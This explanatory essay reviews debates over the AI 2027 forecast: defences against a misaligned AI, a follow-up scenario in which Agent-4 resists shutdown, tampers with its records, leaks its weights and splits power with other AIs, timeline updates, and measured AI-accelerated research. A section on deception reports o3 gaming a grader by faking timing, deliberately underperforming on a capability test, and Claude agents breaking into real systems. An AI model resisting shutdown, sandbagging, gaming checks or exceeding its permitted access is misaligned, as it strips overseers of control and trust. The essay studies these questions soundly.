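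Kokotajlo and his co-authors concede much of this in the scenario. They call the slowdown their best guess at how humanity could "muddle through" with luck, intense technical work and decent people winning power struggles, and say it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. They add that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like it, and invite the companies to publish their own scenarios.

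### Could people defend themselves?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the race ending makes extinction too easy. He published his response in July 2025, and Kokotajlo reposted it with his own replies as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but he sets that disagreement aside. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though medicine in the scenario has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. If technology advances that fast, he argues, defenders should have much of it too.

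The attack in the race ending is biological, so Buterin starts with defences against disease. Cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold. Together these make an 18-fold reduction, and he suggests a range of 10 to 20, enough to stop even measles from spreading. On cybersecurity, he expects software developers with good AI tools to find the dangerous bugs before they release their code. Against persuasion, he wants people to have their own loyal AI, even if it is slightly less intelligent than the one trying to manipulate them.

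Buterin argues that an AI already in a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail, but he does not promise that humans would win. His defences also require that some local security forces are independent of Consensus-1, that it cannot hack them all at once, and that people still want to defend themselves.

Kokotajlo agreed that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, which the team had kept simple partly to save words. His main reply was that the most capable engineers available to build defences would be the misaligned AIs, because in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. These AIs could fund impressive defence projects while neglecting the few that would stop them. Kokotajlo also imagined them absorbing or crushing rival companies during 2028, though he acknowledged that the published scenario does not spell this out.

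The researcher Tom Davidson was more hopeful in the discussion under the post. He suggested that OpenBrain could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defences, ask the AI for its own 50, and treat any good idea missing from the AI's list as a sign of sabotage. He also suggested that one misaligned AI might side with humans and inform on the others. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought misaligned AIs were more likely to split the gains among themselves, because people would probably not make them an offer that was both large enough and credible.

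Buterin's argument is strong against the clean, sudden victory in 2030 but weaker against the events of late 2027, when officials come to trust Agent-5 and stop looking for protection from it. His defences would matter only if someone outside OpenBrain had a capable, trustworthy AI before then. Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead, but he expected making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than that.

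### A race between near-equals

In 2026 the AI Futures Project published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario with such competitors. A participant in the research programme MATS wrote it, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events. In it, two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Kokotajlo admits in his comments that in the original slowdown ending Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies", the weakness Harms had pointed out.

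Closer competition pushes companies to sell powerful models sooner. In the new scenario, one of NeuroMorph's models removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die. The public outrage makes the government more willing to act when the memo about Agent-4 leaks. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and the White House orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other for misalignment. Elara-3 is aligned, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts doubt on the results. The President decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

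By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and has allied with DeepCent's AI. It later spreads its weights across the internet and offers help to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen accept, and it gains control of some of their weapons. In late November 2027 the misaligned AIs put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. In December, after a brief military clash, they offer Elara-3 a deal that gives half of space to DeepCent's AI, a quarter to Agent-4, and a quarter to Elara-3 to hold for the United States and its allies. Consensus-1 enforces the agreement.

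Humanity survives here because one of three companies built an aligned AI, which is close to what Buterin hoped for. But the scenario's writer is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, and chose to have the deal hold partly because that was easier to model than a world war. Kokotajlo finds the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic, though similar events often happen in the team's tabletop exercises. Consensus-1's return is weak evidence that real AIs would settle on such an arrangement, since the writer took the idea from AI 2027. However, the writer first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it upheld a treaty serving many nations, and could not make either work.

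## How well do the answers to Harris's doubts hold up?

Harris asks why some well-informed people see no problem with superintelligence. He also remarks that even cautious people now put it ten years away at most. Kokotajlo thinks Yann LeCun, the best known of the unworried experts, has softened his position.

### What LeCun disputes

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, and was Meta's chief AI scientist when the episode came out. Less than a month later he gave his own dates in a public conversation, transcribed in dig.watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He had no doubt that machines would one day match people in almost every domain, possibly within a decade. But he said that just getting onto a good path there would take "no less than five years. It could be 10, it could be more", and he thought longer was more likely. His estimate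 is close to Harris's ten years but not quite within it. Kokotajlo's remark about softening has some support, since LeCun also puts general AI several years away, rather than decades, in The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals*.

LeCun disagrees mainly about method. He argues that a language model does the same amount of computation for every word, however hard the question, whereas a person can think for a long time before answering. He also argues that text carries too little information about the world, since a four-year-old has taken in as much through vision as the largest language models get from all the public text on the internet. He wants systems that watch video and predict what happens next in an abstract form, ignoring details nobody could predict.

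Models that reason at length before answering already get around part of the first objection, because each extra word brings more computation. LeCun replies that most human thinking uses a mental picture of the situation and doesn't need to be written down, though he made an exception for mathematics and perhaps coding. He made nearly the same exception in Seoul in October 2026, when he said that outside mathematics and software development, today's AI only replays what people already know (박 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, on a Korean news site).

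That exception is a problem for his case against AI 2027, because the takeoff in that scenario starts with coding and doesn't need a robot that understands a kitchen. AIs that were good only at software and mathematics might still speed up AI research, and so help find the new methods LeCun thinks are missing. He does not expect this to happen quickly. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said at the VivaTech conference that language models offered no path to human-level intelligence and that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year".

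LeCun remains unconcerned about the danger. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that many people in AI safety have an agenda to push, and he blamed "paranoia" among effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI risk. The statistician and machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan made a similar complaint to Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. He called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and described many of the worried young employees as naive and inexperienced in engineering. Such remarks may explain why experts distrust one another, but they don't help us estimate how fast AI research is going.

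Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, has a more useful position. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that people should think of AI as a normal technology unless there is a discontinuity, such as AIs improving themselves. He takes that possibility seriously, though he doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. His disagreement with Kokotajlo therefore depends partly on how much AI is already speeding up AI research, which people can measure.

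### The moving dates

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved in both directions since April 2025. The milestones also changed, so the dates are not all for the same event:

| Date of forecast | What the forecasters expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 the likeliest single year for the intelligence explosion; Kokotajlo's median 2028, most co-authors' later |
| June 2025, in the episode | Takeoff around 2028 |
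| Early 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo's median 2029, Lifland's early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: Kokotajlo gives even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher comes later, when a company would choose its AIs over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

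The method behind the 2025 dates had a serious weakness. It extrapolated the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of the coding tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In one version, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, all the doublings, however many, fit into 10*T* months, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The horizon therefore becomes infinite on a fixed date. A critic who writes as titotal pointed this out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), and objected that the result hardly depended on how capable AIs were at the start.

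Kokotajlo's team later conceded much of this. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They also acknowledged that people strongly disagree about whether the trend should keep steepening. By then they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

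Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), also graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75% when more data came in by July. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's year-long takeoff would fall somewhere between late 2027 and mid-2029.

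The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction is used. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the team's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. Because the authors chose what to grade and how to average it, the 65% is best read as a rough sign that the scenario predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred.

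In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August update shortened the team's forecasts only slightly. No one on the team expected the outside measurement that followed.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's staff reviewed internal test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about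 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

A doubling in the pace of overall progress implies that researchers' own work has sped up by much more, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study.) Growth in computing power has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving two to three times faster. If experiments and researchers' labour matter equally, doubling the speed of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. Easy ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra guesses that researchers now do ten days' work in a day. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

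The central estimate is shaky. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, saying it could speed up competitors. Outsiders can't check the doubling, let alone the 80%.

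Faster research also does not necessarily mean immediate danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Kokotajlo's team reacted within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times faster, which would put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They see a 35–65% chance that AIs will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

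This was a large change for one report to cause. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. The team tried several simpler extrapolations, which mostly pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of these draw on the same METR findings or on Anthropic's own figures, so they are not independent confirmations. The team also could not reach a firm conclusion about why its model had been wrong.

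Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, looked at the same situation and still expects a much later date. His median for the full automation of work is 2040, according to a conversation with Kokotajlo reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil doubts that AIs could make enormous progress with a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data. The feedback would have to continue through many orders of magnitude before fading, and he thinks the evidence supports only a 10–20% chance of that within three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He expects current weaknesses, such as AIs' need for large amounts of data, to disappear once research is fully automated and speeds up.

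METR's result shows that AI can help researchers go faster, which Erdil could accept, but one year of doubled speed cannot show how long the feedback would last, so it does not settle which of them is right. Erdil's median, 14 years away, also contradicts Harris's remark. But he gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and he and Kokotajlo agree that either figure warrants a serious plan.

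### Is it deception?

Harris also wonders whether people are anthropomorphising when they describe a language model as deceptive. Kokotajlo answers by distinguishing between sycophancy, reward hacking and scheming. This helps because the three behaviours differ in how much they require something like intention.

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and bad ideas. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in standard tests and a trial with users. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific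 test for sycophancy and went ahead. Users' ratings rewarded agreement, which is enough to explain the model's behaviour without any plan to deceive.

A model that reward-hacks gets a high score without doing what the task was for. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR describes asking OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. The model found the correct answer that the grading software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed extremely fast. On the set of AI research tasks that included this one, o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts. METR also asked o3 ten times whether such a solution matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. Misunderstanding the user is therefore a poor explanation for the cheating, though nobody can say whether the model "wanted" anything.

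Scheming means secretly pursuing a goal that people did not intend. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, looked for it in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). In one test, a model that had to answer chemistry questions came across a document stating that models scoring above 50% would not be deployed. o3 sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose, and its chain of thought showed why. Across a wide range of tests, it took hidden actions 13% of the time. After the researchers trained it to reason from written principles against deception, the rate fell to 0.4%.

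The researchers built these situations to tempt the model, so 13% is not an estimate of how often it schemes in ordinary use. The improvement is also uncertain, because after training the model more often recognised that it was being tested, and recognising this made it behave better.

LeCun has a simpler explanation for the incidents of 2026, including the one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. Anthropic's incidents partly support him. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a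 configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, so they don't closely resemble Agent-4's scheming. But a better sandbox would have fixed only part of the problem, since a careful human tester would have stopped on realising that the targets were real.

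Training can reduce such behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) describes how Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test built from fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although the training cases were very different from the test. Training on cases like those in the test also reduced misbehaviour on the test, but did not help in separate audits. The same problem arises in AI 2027 when OpenBrain trains away the warning signs and leaves the goals in place. The experiment suggests that explaining the reasons for good behaviour carries over to new situations better than drilling the behaviour, at least in these models.

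Independent tests reported in December 2026 found that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated far less than their rivals' agents, according to *The Wire* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's daily list of AI news. So Kokotajlo's distinctions hold up well, and the evidence for reward hacking is much stronger than the evidence for lasting secret goals. Harris also treats misuse as a separate danger that would remain even if alignment were solved, because an AI that reliably did what people wanted could do it for someone malicious.

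### Can anyone stop?

Harris asks whether the companies expect things to go well or think stopping is impossible. Kokotajlo says they believe both. The second belief rests on the arms-race argument that whoever stops gives the lead to someone else, who may be less careful, and superintelligence arrives anyway.

By late 2026, confidence inside these companies seemed to be mixed with fear. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that employees "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Forlini also cites a Financial Times report that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could do serious harm. They kept building, which is at least consistent with the arms-race argument.

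The companies' position on stopping has moved further. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now talk of "pacing" AI, the term in the title of *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model and introduced a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to headlines collected by AI Forecast Ledger. OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call without giving specifics, according to the same list. One company can evidently pause for a while, but a short delay by a company near the front doesn't show whether it would let a rival pass it.

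Kokotajlo's team want something far larger, a delay of superintelligence until 2040. Their proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, relies on an international agreement. In November, Lifland and colleagues urged an industry-wide pause first, because they believe companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. They also warned that China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and perhaps the model itself. That warning weakens the usual case for racing, since a lead that a rival can steal provides little safety.

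The governments have barely begun. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. He gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, neither side's written statements mentioned this agreement. Even if both governments keep to it, it would not slow the training of AI models.

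There is a serious case that a verified slowdown cannot work. Inspectors can count chips and find large data centres, but the takeoff Kokotajlo fears would come mostly from better algorithms running on chips that companies already own, and those algorithms are much harder to measure. METR had months of cooperation from Anthropic and still found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic would not let competitors see most of that evidence. A treaty would require American and Chinese companies to show comparable secrets to inspectors their rivals trusted.

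Limiting capabilities is difficult too. In late November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested that the limit could be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

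Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. LeCun opposes slowing down at all because he expects gradual progress in many fields rather than one system that suddenly becomes superhuman. If they are right about the technology, there is more time to negotiate, and limits on chips would restrain progress better. If Kokotajlo is right, an agreement is more urgent and harder to check. Inspectors could still limit what the largest data centres run. This would be cruder than measuring algorithms but would not require inspectors to understand them.

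Erdil and Kokotajlo do agree on one practical step. Patel reports that both think the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence may require a global treaty. The arms-race argument assumes that neither side will accept limits. That may be true, but a few months of vague talks are not enough to establish it.
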